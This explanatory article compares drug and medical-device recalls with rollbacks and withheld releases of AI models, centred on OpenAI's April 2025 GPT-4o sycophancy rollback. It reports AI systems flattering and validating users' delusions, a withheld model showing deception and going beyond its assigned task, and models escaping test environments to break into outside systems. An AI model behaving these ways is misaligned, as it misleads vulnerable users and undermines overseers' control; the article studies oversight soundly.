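# Recalls and withdrawals of drugs and medical devices compared with rollbacks of deployed AI models

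## What counts as a recall, a correction, a withdrawal or a rollback

In July 2018 several companies recalled valsartan, a common blood-pressure medicine, from the US market because the active ingredient from one Chinese manufacturer contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the updated version's responses flattered users.

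Both were corrective actions, a term that covers any step to remove or reduce a fault in a product already in use, from a small patch to full withdrawal. Makers of drugs and medical devices take such steps under long-standing, detailed rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its recall definitions in 1978, and European legislators have written their own. AI developers also patch, restrict, roll back and withdraw products, but their terms come mostly from software engineering and have no fixed legal meaning. Comparing the two practices requires matching the terms used in each, and some terms have no equivalent.

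### The legal words for drugs and devices

The US definitions of a recall and a correction are in section 7.3 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A recall occurs when a firm removes or corrects a marketed product that the FDA considers to violate the law seriously enough to justify legal action, such as seizure. The product doesn't have to be returned, because a correction is enough. Corrections include repairing, modifying, relabelling, inspecting or destroying a product without moving it elsewhere, as well as monitoring the patients who have it. If a manufacturer replaces dangerous and unlawful software on a hospital's infusion pumps, that is a recall even if the pumps stay in the hospital.

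Market withdrawals, in the US sense, and stock recoveries are not recalls. A market withdrawal is a removal or correction where the violation is too minor for legal action or where there is no violation, as when a firm rotates old stock. A stock recovery concerns goods that the firm has not marketed or that have not left its direct control, meaning that they are on premises it owns or controls and it has released no part of the lot for sale or use. A firm that trucks boxes back to its warehouse may be conducting a recall or a US market withdrawal, depending on whether the contents violate the law and how seriously. Only a recall receives a recall class, the FDA's grade of the hazard.

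European device law gives the same words narrower meanings. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, a recall is a measure that aims to get a device back from the end user. A withdrawal stops a device that is still in the supply chain from going any further. Neither word covers a repair on the spot. For that there is the field safety corrective action, which a manufacturer takes for technical or medical reasons to prevent a serious incident with a device on the market, or to make one less likely. The manufacturer informs users or customers through a field safety notice. "Serious incident" is broad: it takes in deaths, serious deterioration in someone's health and serious threats to public health, and also events that might have led to these or might still do so. The infusion pumps would therefore be the subject of a recall in the United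 States and of a field safety corrective action, but no recall, in the EU. (These are the definitions of 2017. The European Union has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from 19 July 2026.)

Software counts as a device under the regulation if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The regulation's terms therefore already apply to an AI program that reads X-rays. They do not apply to a general chatbot, even if many people ask it about their symptoms, because the definition depends on the maker's intention.

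For medicines, action against a faulty batch also differs from action against a drug that should no longer be on sale. The valsartan recalls concerned products made with a contaminated ingredient, but valsartan remained an approved drug and patients could switch to tablets from an unaffected supplier. When a regulator suspends or revokes a marketing authorisation, the decision covers the whole drug, including batches that were made correctly. In April 2023 the FDA withdrew its approval of Makena, an injection against premature birth, because a follow-up trial had failed to confirm any benefit, although there was nothing wrong with the batches. A suspension is temporary and can end when the company produces the missing evidence, while after a revocation the company has to apply for a new authorisation.

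This distinction applies only partly to AI. Every user of a given model version gets the same weights, so a fault in them is more like a fault in a drug's design than a spoiled batch, and there is no unaffected batch to supply instead. A rollback gives users an earlier version, which may lack the fault but is a somewhat different product with faults of its own. General-purpose models also do not need a marketing authorisation like the one drugs need, so an authority usually has nothing to suspend or revoke and must use other legal means to intervene.

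### The parts of a deployed AI system

The term "the model" commonly refers to a set of components, most of which an operator can change without changing the others. The main component is the weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. Because engineers usually cannot find an unwanted behaviour in the weights and delete it like a line of code, they either train the model further, test the result and release a new version, or replace the deployed version with an earlier one, which is called a rollback.

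A deployed system also has parts outside the model's weights that are quicker to change. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Editing it takes minutes and affects the next conversation, though the model may follow the new instructions unreliably. Safety classifiers are separate filters, often smaller models, that estimate how dangerous a request or answer is. In the simplest arrangement, the classifier scores each text, and the system blocks any text that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones. The operator can change the threshold immediately, but needs a better classifier to both miss fewer dangerous requests and block fewer innocent ones.

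Routing determines which model answers a request. A large service may run several models at once and send some requests or users to a fallback model when the usual one is blocked or withdrawn. Tools let a model act as well as write, for example by searching the web, running code, opening files or sending email. Memory stores notes from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones.

Suppose a model starts sending emails that nobody asked for. The developer can retrain it, forbid the behaviour in the system prompt, screen outgoing messages with a classifier, route email tasks to an older model or remove the email tool. Only retraining changes the model's tendency to send them. A new prompt or classifier is a patch, a change that leaves the model version in place, and it may work well or badly. Even after a rollback of the weights, notes that the faulty version wrote into memory remain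 until someone deletes them.

Device law provides for a Unique Device Identifier, a code that lets anyone unambiguously identify a specific device on the market. The name of an AI model identifies its weights at best, so two people who use the same named model a week apart may get different system prompts, filters and tools, and neither can easily tell.

### Where the weights are

How fully a developer can make any of these changes depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send text and receive answers, but they don't receive the weights. In a consumer app, the developer can replace the model overnight, and users may learn of it only from a change in the tone of the answers.

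Business customers who build on a hosted model often want more stability, so developers also sell access to snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of the model. OpenAI, for example, has offered GPT-4o both under its plain name, which pointed to the version the company currently recommended, and under names ending in a date. A customer who chooses a dated name avoids any faults introduced in later versions but also misses their fixes. If a snapshot is faulty, redirecting the plain name doesn't help customers who chose that snapshot, so the developer has to shut it down or persuade them to move to another version. Snapshots also make rollback possible, because a company can return only to a version that it has kept and still has the capacity to run.

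Many customers reach a model through an intermediary. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, resells access to Anthropic's Claude models, and a corrective action for Bedrock customers also has to go through Amazon's systems and notices. Other customers never deal with the model directly, because they use a product that another firm has built on it. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which contains the law's definitions, calls that firm a "downstream provider" and distinguishes the general-purpose AI model from the AI systems that incorporate it. One faulty model can therefore be part of many systems that its developer did not make.

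Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines. The developer can take down the download page but cannot turn off the copies already made.

### Where the legal words fit badly

A hosted model is on the market, since people pay for it and millions use it, but its weights have never left the control of the developer and its partners. US rules treat action on goods under a firm's control as stock recovery, but only if the firm has released none of the lot for use. The rules for marketed goods are written for products that are somewhere else and that someone must fetch or fix. A hosted model therefore partly fits both categories. "Removal" has hardly any meaning for it because there is nothing to return, so nearly everything a developer does to it would be a correction.

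The legal half of the US definition of a recall is harder to apply to AI models than the physical half. A recall involves a product that violates the law, and US law contains few safety standards that a general-purpose model as such could violate. By strict analogy, a developer that pulled a dangerous but legal model would be carrying out a US "market withdrawal", a category that also covers routine stock rotation and would be an absurd label for a serious hazard. Anyone who applies the FDA's terms to AI therefore needs a criterion other than legal violation to separate grave cases from routine ones.

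The draft EU AI Act followed ordinary product law and defined recall as a measure to achieve the return of an AI system to its provider. The final text also includes any measure aimed at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of the system, so switching off a hosted system now qualifies. The draft defined withdrawal as a measure to prevent the distribution, display and offer of a system, while the final text defines it as a measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A workable way to apply these definitions to a hosted system is to say that a provider withdraws it by closing it to new customers while existing ones keep using it, and recalls it by shutting it off for everyone.

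The definitions in Article 3 leave gaps. Recall applies to systems "made available to deployers", and someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Read literally, the definition would exclude disabling a chatbot that only private individuals use. Article 3 also defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models, although the fault will often lie in the model.

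Rollback does not appear among the definitions, and its classification depends on what counts as the product. If the product is ChatGPT, a rollback changes a component and the product stays in use, but if the product is one particular version of GPT-4o, the rollback takes it out of service. Both readings are valid. The first matches what users notice, while the second is better for record-keeping because the developer must then state which version had the fault and when it stopped running. In Europe, a repair can itself be a "substantial modification" if the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee the change and it either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

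Ethicists working from the draft Act in 2023 proposed a functional definition instead. They defined recalling an AI system as any action that prevents people from using the faulty system, temporarily or permanently, and so averts possible harm. The definition applies whether or not anything is returned and regardless of who ordered the action, so it does not distinguish recall from withdrawal. It suits hosted models, whose use can be stopped by cutting off access rather than collecting goods, but it is very broad. The ethicists counted Midjourney's suspension of free trials in 2023 as a recall, even though paying customers kept the same model. Midjourney, an image-generation company, had suspended the trials amid heavy demand and misuse, including fake pictures of public figures. The ethicists also counted Galactica, a science-writing model whose public demonstration Meta took offline after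 three days in November 2022, although Meta had also published the weights, which remained available to researchers. A definition based on preventing use therefore needs to specify whose use must be prevented and through which channel.

The table lists the most common steps alongside the legal terms. The two middle columns are analogies, because neither set of rules applies to a general-purpose model. In the US column, a correction or removal would count as a recall only if the product also broke the law.

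| What the developer does | US drug and device rules | EU device rules | EU AI Act, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the system prompt or adds a classifier | Correction | Field safety corrective action, if it lowers the risk of a serious incident | No defined term |
| Rolls all users back to an earlier version | Correction | Field safety corrective action, on the same condition | Recall, if the version counts as the system; otherwise a modification |
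| Closes a hosted system to new customers | No close match | Withdrawal | Withdrawal |
| Switches a hosted system off for everyone | Correction, at a stretch | No close match, as nothing returns | Recall |
| Takes down the download page of an open-weight model | Removal, but not of existing copies | Withdrawal | Withdrawal, if the model is part of a system |
| Cancels a model before release | Stock recovery | No defined term | No defined term |

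### Models held back before release

The last row matters because news reports often describe a cancelled or postponed launch in the language of recalls. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the decision as a delay, while other reports call it a cancellation. It adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this gain against unauthorised behaviour.

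Whichever word is right, no customer lost anything, because the announcement concerned only GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not been released. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had come out earlier that month. In FDA terms, the cancellation was closest to a stock recovery. Under the EU AI Act it was not even that, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

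Anthropic's case is easier to misread because the company disclosed several measures at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer will keep it from use, by choice or under compulsion, at signs of trouble. According to a passage of the essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found to be below the standard such models require. It had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new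 essay*, reported that the company had separately delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop confused this delay with the release pause and reported that the pause would last six weeks. In the passage it quotes, the pause depends on improving the classifiers and has no set end date.

OpenAI was waiting for the model itself to behave better, which suggests further training. Anthropic was waiting for a filter around the model to be ready, so its pause could in principle end with the weights unchanged.

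In neither case did the company have to correct a product that the public had already received. But whether a product has reached the market is a less reliable test for AI than for pills, because a developer's own staff may use a model heavily before any customer does. CyberScoop reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others got out of internal testing environments, and that some of them broke into real outside systems. A company that restricts its employees' use of an unreleased model is correcting something that is already in use but that it has never sold, and none of the legal definitions of recall or withdrawal covers that. Device law treats the corresponding stage separately. The European Union excludes investigational devices from its definition of making a device available on the market, and its rules for clinical investigations involve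 a sponsor who takes responsibility, an ethics committee, and subjects who have given informed consent, unlike the people whose systems a test model breaks into.

A drug company cannot launch a drug until a regulator has examined the evidence and approved it. OpenAI and Anthropic made their decisions themselves. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's choice but wanted independent oversight and a way to establish how the company had reached its decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Outsiders can test a car's brakes, but Baronchelli conceded that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was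 to cause harm.

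## Deciding that a product in use must be corrected

OpenAI's own tests led it to decide against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Once a product is in use, much of the evidence of a fault comes from sources other than the company's tests, such as injured patients, annoyed customers, or an inspector reading a firm's complaint files. Someone then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to act on. This has often taken years for drugs, while OpenAI took about three days for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, although the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

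### Medical devices: reports, complaints and inspections

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, and about certain malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of the rules in five jurisdictions, gives the US manufacturer's deadline as 30 calendar days. In the EU, a manufacturer has two days to report a serious public health threat, ten for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and fifteen for other serious incidents. These reporting deadlines don't apply to deciding what to do about an incident.

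FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they receive and review 2 to 4 million such reports a year. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) counts about 900 device recalls a year, or at least two thousand reports for every recall. A single report is rarely enough to show that a device needs correcting, since it may describe a faulty device, a mistake in using a sound one, or a patient who would have died anyway.

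The manufacturer nearly always makes the decision. GAO analysed the 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. In 3,788 of them, or 96%, the manufacturer identified the fault and started the recall voluntarily. In another 145, the FDA identified the fault and the manufacturer then recalled the device. The FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none. It has had the power to order device recalls since 1990 and has used it four times, most recently in 1992. A firm that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting, so the agency often learns of the decision afterwards.

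The 96% figure is weaker evidence of manufacturers' vigilance than it looks. When hospitals or patients complain to a manufacturer and it then starts a recall, the manufacturer presumably counts as having identified the fault. The figure also leaves out faults that a firm knew about but never recalled a product for. One of GAO's examples could easily have been such a case. In 2023 an FDA investigator inspected the maker of a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia and found that some blankets had overheated and burned people's skin. The firm had not reported the burns, although the law required it to, and had no proper procedure for doing so. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the firm began its recall nine months later.

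In another case, the FDA wrote to health care providers in 2022 about adverse event reports that a silicone breathing tube could block a patient's airway. Two days later the manufacturer issued a safety notice with advice on what to do if a blockage occurred. It did not tell customers to stop using the tubes and remove them until July 2024, more than four years after the first complaint, in March 2020. By then it had received 77 complaints, some describing brain injury or death.

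### Drugs: years between the first report and the withdrawal

Drugs have a long historical record of such delays. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and the medical literature for every medicine that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of suspected adverse reactions. They excluded over-the-counter and herbal products, and products withdrawn for commercial reasons or contamination, so the valsartan recalls would not count. For each drug they recorded the years of its launch, the first report of the relevant reaction and the first withdrawal in any country. One reviewer extracted the data and a second checked them.

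The median interval from first report to first withdrawal was 6 years, and the middle half of the drugs fell between 1 and 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was 3 years, and the middle half fell between 0 and 8. The median time from launch for these later drugs was 4 years to the first report and 10 years to withdrawal.

Over the decades, the first reports came sooner after launch, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent reduction in the time from report to withdrawal. They did note that over 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within 5 years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole set. Any apparent improvement among recent launches needs some caution. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the data only if some country had withdrawn it by 2014, so any delay recorded for it had to be short.

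The quality of the evidence is part of the explanation. For 71% of the withdrawn drugs, the best evidence available before the withdrawal was case reports, in which a doctor describes what happened to one or a few patients. Randomised trials or systematic reviews of them supported only about 7% of the withdrawals. A case report can raise a suspicion that a drug damages the liver, but it can't show how many of the patients taking the drug would have suffered liver damage without it. Regulators therefore have to choose between leaving patients exposed while they wait for a proper study and risking the needless removal of a useful drug. Authorities made different choices, and in 39% of cases only one country withdrew the drug.

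Even after a death is reported, withdrawing a drug often takes years. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 drugs for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death and 12 more in the second year. The other 38 (47%) took longer than two years. In an extreme case, the painkiller metamizole was first withdrawn in 1974, in Norway and Sweden, 22 years after the first recorded death. Some of the delay may have been reasonable, because Onakpoya and colleagues counted from the first death that anyone attributed to the drug, and that attribution was not always well founded. They also point out that the criteria for withdrawing a drug are not well established.

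Their measurements start from a published report, so they leave out the time between a patient's reaction and the report. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured that delay for six drugs in the FDA's data. Reports of reactions already known to occur with a drug reached the agency after a median of 99 to 126 days, depending on the drug. For unknown reactions, the median was 173 to 328 days. For the antibiotic telithromycin, the median fell from 328 days to 16 after the FDA issued an advisory about the reaction. Doctors report much faster when they know what to look for, but that is of little help with a fault that nobody has yet described.

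### Medical devices that already contain AI

The two practices overlap in AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. These devices contain trained models but fall under the ordinary recall rules, so researchers can look up how often and how soon firms have recalled them.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 research letter by Lee, Kramer and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*, checked 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, with each pairing of a recall number and a device counted as one event. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, accounting for 109 events. Seventy-nine events (43%) occurred within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate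 that earlier research had found for all devices cleared by the same route.

That route, called 510(k), lets a firm sell a device after showing it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It doesn't require prospective testing on people. Lee and colleagues sorted the devices by the validation described in their public FDA summaries (none, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial). The odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Each estimate is adjusted for the other factor, clearance year and medical specialty.

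A device cleared last month has had little time to be recalled, and a simple comparison of recalled with unrecalled devices can mistake youth for safety. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, dealt with this by modelling the time to recall. They followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or until 31 August 2024, whichever came first. Firms had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, after a median of 458 days. In the model, the probability of a recall by time *t* is

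F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^α · e^η)

where λ and α set the scale and shape of a curve common to all devices, and η adds up the weighted characteristics of the particular device. A hazard ratio of 2 for some characteristic means that it doubles e^η, and with it the rate at which firms recall devices that they have not recalled so far.

The raw figures showed the same pattern as the earlier letter. Firms had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing. The association was much weaker in the full model. Missing information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect or even a small protective one. Ren and colleagues still list it among the factors that raise the risk, because their threshold was an 80% probability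 that the ratio exceeds 1. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the model estimates the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, again with wide and overlapping intervals. Some of the difference from the raw figures arises because the statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero, which is sensible with 43 recalls and more than thirty candidate factors. Devices that combine software with hardware showed a much clearer association with recalls, with a hazard ratio of 4.45 compared with standalone software.

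Both studies draw on the same FDA list and many of the same recalls, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither study can show that skipping a clinical study causes recalls, because firms choose which devices to study, and the unstudied devices may differ in other ways. "Has a clinical study" is also a coarse label. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied the sample of 903, only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with reported studies came with any details of the study's design.

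A recall reflects both a fault and somebody's decision to act on it, so a device that nobody monitors never gets recalled. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. But public companies might also have more recalls because they have more users, better complaint departments and more cautious lawyers, and so act on faults that a small private firm would have left alone. Lee and colleagues also could not count repairs made through software updates that firms had not labelled as recalls. There may be many of these. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of how AI errors reach patients, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. The review adds that adverse event reports give no reliable estimate of how often AI devices harm patients.

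Recall records show that a firm can recall a device before it knows what went wrong. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by the cause recorded in the FDA's data. Software design was the most common cause, at 42%. In another 23%, the cause was listed as still under investigation by the firm, compared with 9% for 510(k) devices in general, though some firms may never have updated the entry.

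### GPT-4o, 24 to 29 April 2025

OpenAI also acted before it had a full explanation when it rolled back its GPT-4o update. The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. The company described the causes of the fault in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights determine what the model learns. For this update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial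 when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal but two points higher on user ratings. The honest answer earns more reward until the ratings carry half the weight of the main signal. Above that, the flattering answer earns more, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

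Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who got the new version with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites public datasets that researchers had already built to test for it.

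The remaining check was what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some had found the behaviour slightly off. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, gives a stronger version from employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. HH had won the A/B tests because users came back more often, according to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, and management approved it.

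The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback. Users were posting their conversations. In one, a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

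Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour quickly. On Monday 28 April it began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the company published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on Tuesday 29 April. In it, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account three days later, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call".

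It is unclear how much the public complaints mattered. OpenAI said it was monitoring user feedback, among other things, and VentureBeat reported that widespread user reports came before the rollback. If the fault had been less embarrassing, the company's own measures might well have stayed favourable, since they were the same kind it had relied on to approve the launch. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the staff's impressions.

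### Whether the promised changes worked

OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality, even when it could not measure them precisely and even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced this update, but promised to announce even subtle ones in future.

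Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those it wanted. He later asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether ChatGPT was now fixed. Nobody outside the company could settle this. Georgetown Law noted at the end of July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had arranged no independent verification. It was also unclear who had authorised the update.

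A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a sycophancy score, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that succeeded it. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had begun to measure the fault, but it had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, and a model trained on a score can improve more on the score than on the behaviour it is meant to measure. User ratings had failed in much the same way in April. The tests on real traffic are better evidence, though they were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself.

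Later that year the company also found that its model's responses to people in distress could be improved. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The version in use until then had therefore been giving such responses much more often.

The promise to block launches is harder to check, because the public usually doesn't learn about a blocked launch. One exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026 partly because of deception, one of the behaviours it had said in May 2025 would block a launch. That decision fits the promise, but one disclosed case doesn't show how many doubtful models OpenAI approved.

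### Why the delays differ

The table puts the delays side by side, using the figures from Onakpoya and colleagues, Ren and colleagues and OpenAI.

| Product | Launch or authorisation to action | First report to action | Action counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn | Median 10 years | Median 3 years | First withdrawal in any country |
| AI-enabled medical devices, if recalled | Median 458 days | Not measured | Recall, including corrections |
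| GPT-4o update | About 3 days to the patch, 5 to the end of the rollback | At most the same | Patch, then rollback |

Part of the difference arises because the rows count different kinds of action. Withdrawal is the last resort for a drug, and regulators have often added warnings to the label years earlier. A device recall can be as mild as a software correction. The drug and device figures are medians over many products, whereas GPT-4o is a single case that became famous partly because it was so conspicuous. Nobody has compiled a comparable list of faults in deployed AI models, so the typical delay for models is unknown.

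Even so, a gap between years and days is too large to be an artefact, and much of it has to do with how quickly people are exposed to the product. If a drug causes a reaction in one patient in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to take it before there is a 95% chance of at least one case (1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95). A new drug may need years to reach that many patients. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and all of those on GPT-4o received the update within two days. In an audience of that size, a fault that affected one user in a million would still affect 500 people in a week. Rapid exposure reveals faults sooner but also spreads harm faster, so a three-day delay for a chatbot is not necessarily small.

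Exposure only helps if someone recognises the fault. A user could see the flattery in the first reply and prove it with a screenshot. Drug reactions are often invisible for years, and even then it may be unclear whether the drug caused them. Cancer was the reason for 13% of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, and a doctor who sees a patient with cancer has no particular reason to suspect a tablet taken a decade ago. AI devices probably fall in between. If the software misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist may catch it and nobody may report the software; otherwise the error comes to light when the patient returns.

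The decision also depends on the losses that acting would cause. Roughly, it makes sense to act once p × H exceeds C, where p is the probability that the fault is real, H is the harm expected while waiting for certainty, and C is the loss from acting. OpenAI's C was low because it had kept the previous version, users had been content with that version a week earlier, and the company could reissue the update if the alarm proved false. It could therefore act on two days of complaints. Withdrawing a drug may deprive patients of the only treatment that works for them and the manufacturer of its revenue, so both regulator and firm want a higher p first. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend considering temporary suspensions and restrictions while studies are under way, which would lower C and allow earlier action on weaker evidence.

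These explanations also suggest which faults AI developers will be slow to correct. Sycophancy came to light in April because the update made it obvious. Users in the A/B test had preferred the new version, and satisfied users have little reason to complain. Some users grew so attached to GPT-4o that they protested when OpenAI later moved to retire it. A milder form of sycophancy, or one skilful enough to pass for good judgement, would have earned the same thumbs-up ratings without leading users to share screenshots. Developers are also likely to be slow to correct faults that users can't notice, such as a subtle error in advice on a subject the user doesn't know.

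There is some evidence that this happened with GPT-4o. The rollback returned users to the March version, which, according to The Decoder, also had sycophancy problems. When OpenAI compared its models for the GPT-5 release in August, the latest GPT-4o still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its successor. OpenAI had corrected the obvious sycophancy within five days, but less obvious sycophancy remained in use for more than three months after the rollback.

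## Grading how serious the fault is

OpenAI corrected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 without grading the fault. When a firm recalls a drug or device in the United States, FDA scientists carry out a health hazard evaluation, and the agency then puts the recall in Class I, II or III. The class depends only on the danger to health, not on blame or the cost of the recall.

### The six factors

Section 7.41 of Title 21, *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, requires an ad hoc committee of FDA scientists to consider at least six factors. The July 2021 version of the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* adds a worksheet and a list of questions for the committee.

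The committee starts with injuries and diseases that have already occurred. It records any evidence linking them to the product, whether the people harmed had followed the directions, and whether the cause was misuse, poor quality, the design or bad instructions.

The committee next considers whether existing conditions, such as diabetes or heart disease, could make someone more vulnerable. It also considers whether such a condition could hide the danger, as when a patient who is always short of breath fails to notice that a ventilator is delivering too little air. Members must support their conclusions with scientific documentation as far as possible, or label them as opinion.

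The third factor is the hazard to different groups, especially those at greatest risk, such as infants, the elderly or surgical patients. The fourth is the seriousness of the harm, which the FDA's guidance divides into five levels, from life-threatening to no disability or complaints.

The fifth factor is likelihood, which the committee rates as "every time", "reasonable probability", "remote", "unlikely" or "unknown". These ratings have no numerical values, but the committee does compare the injuries so far with total exposure, since ten injuries among 1,000 implants indicate a higher risk than ten among a million. The sixth factor is the immediate and long-range consequences, including whether patients have another treatment.

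The FDA's recall staff have no formula for combining the answers and choose the class whose definition fits best. Medical staff may separately assess whether removing the product would cause a shortage, but the FDA instructs them to keep this out of the hazard grade. Patients' need for a drug doesn't make it less dangerous, although that need still has some effect on the grade through the question about other treatments.

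### Three classes of recall

Section 7.3 of eCFR's *Title 21* defines recall classes by both the severity and the probability of harm. A recall is Class I if there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious adverse health consequences or death. GAO cites blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart's left ventricle, causing serious injuries and deaths.

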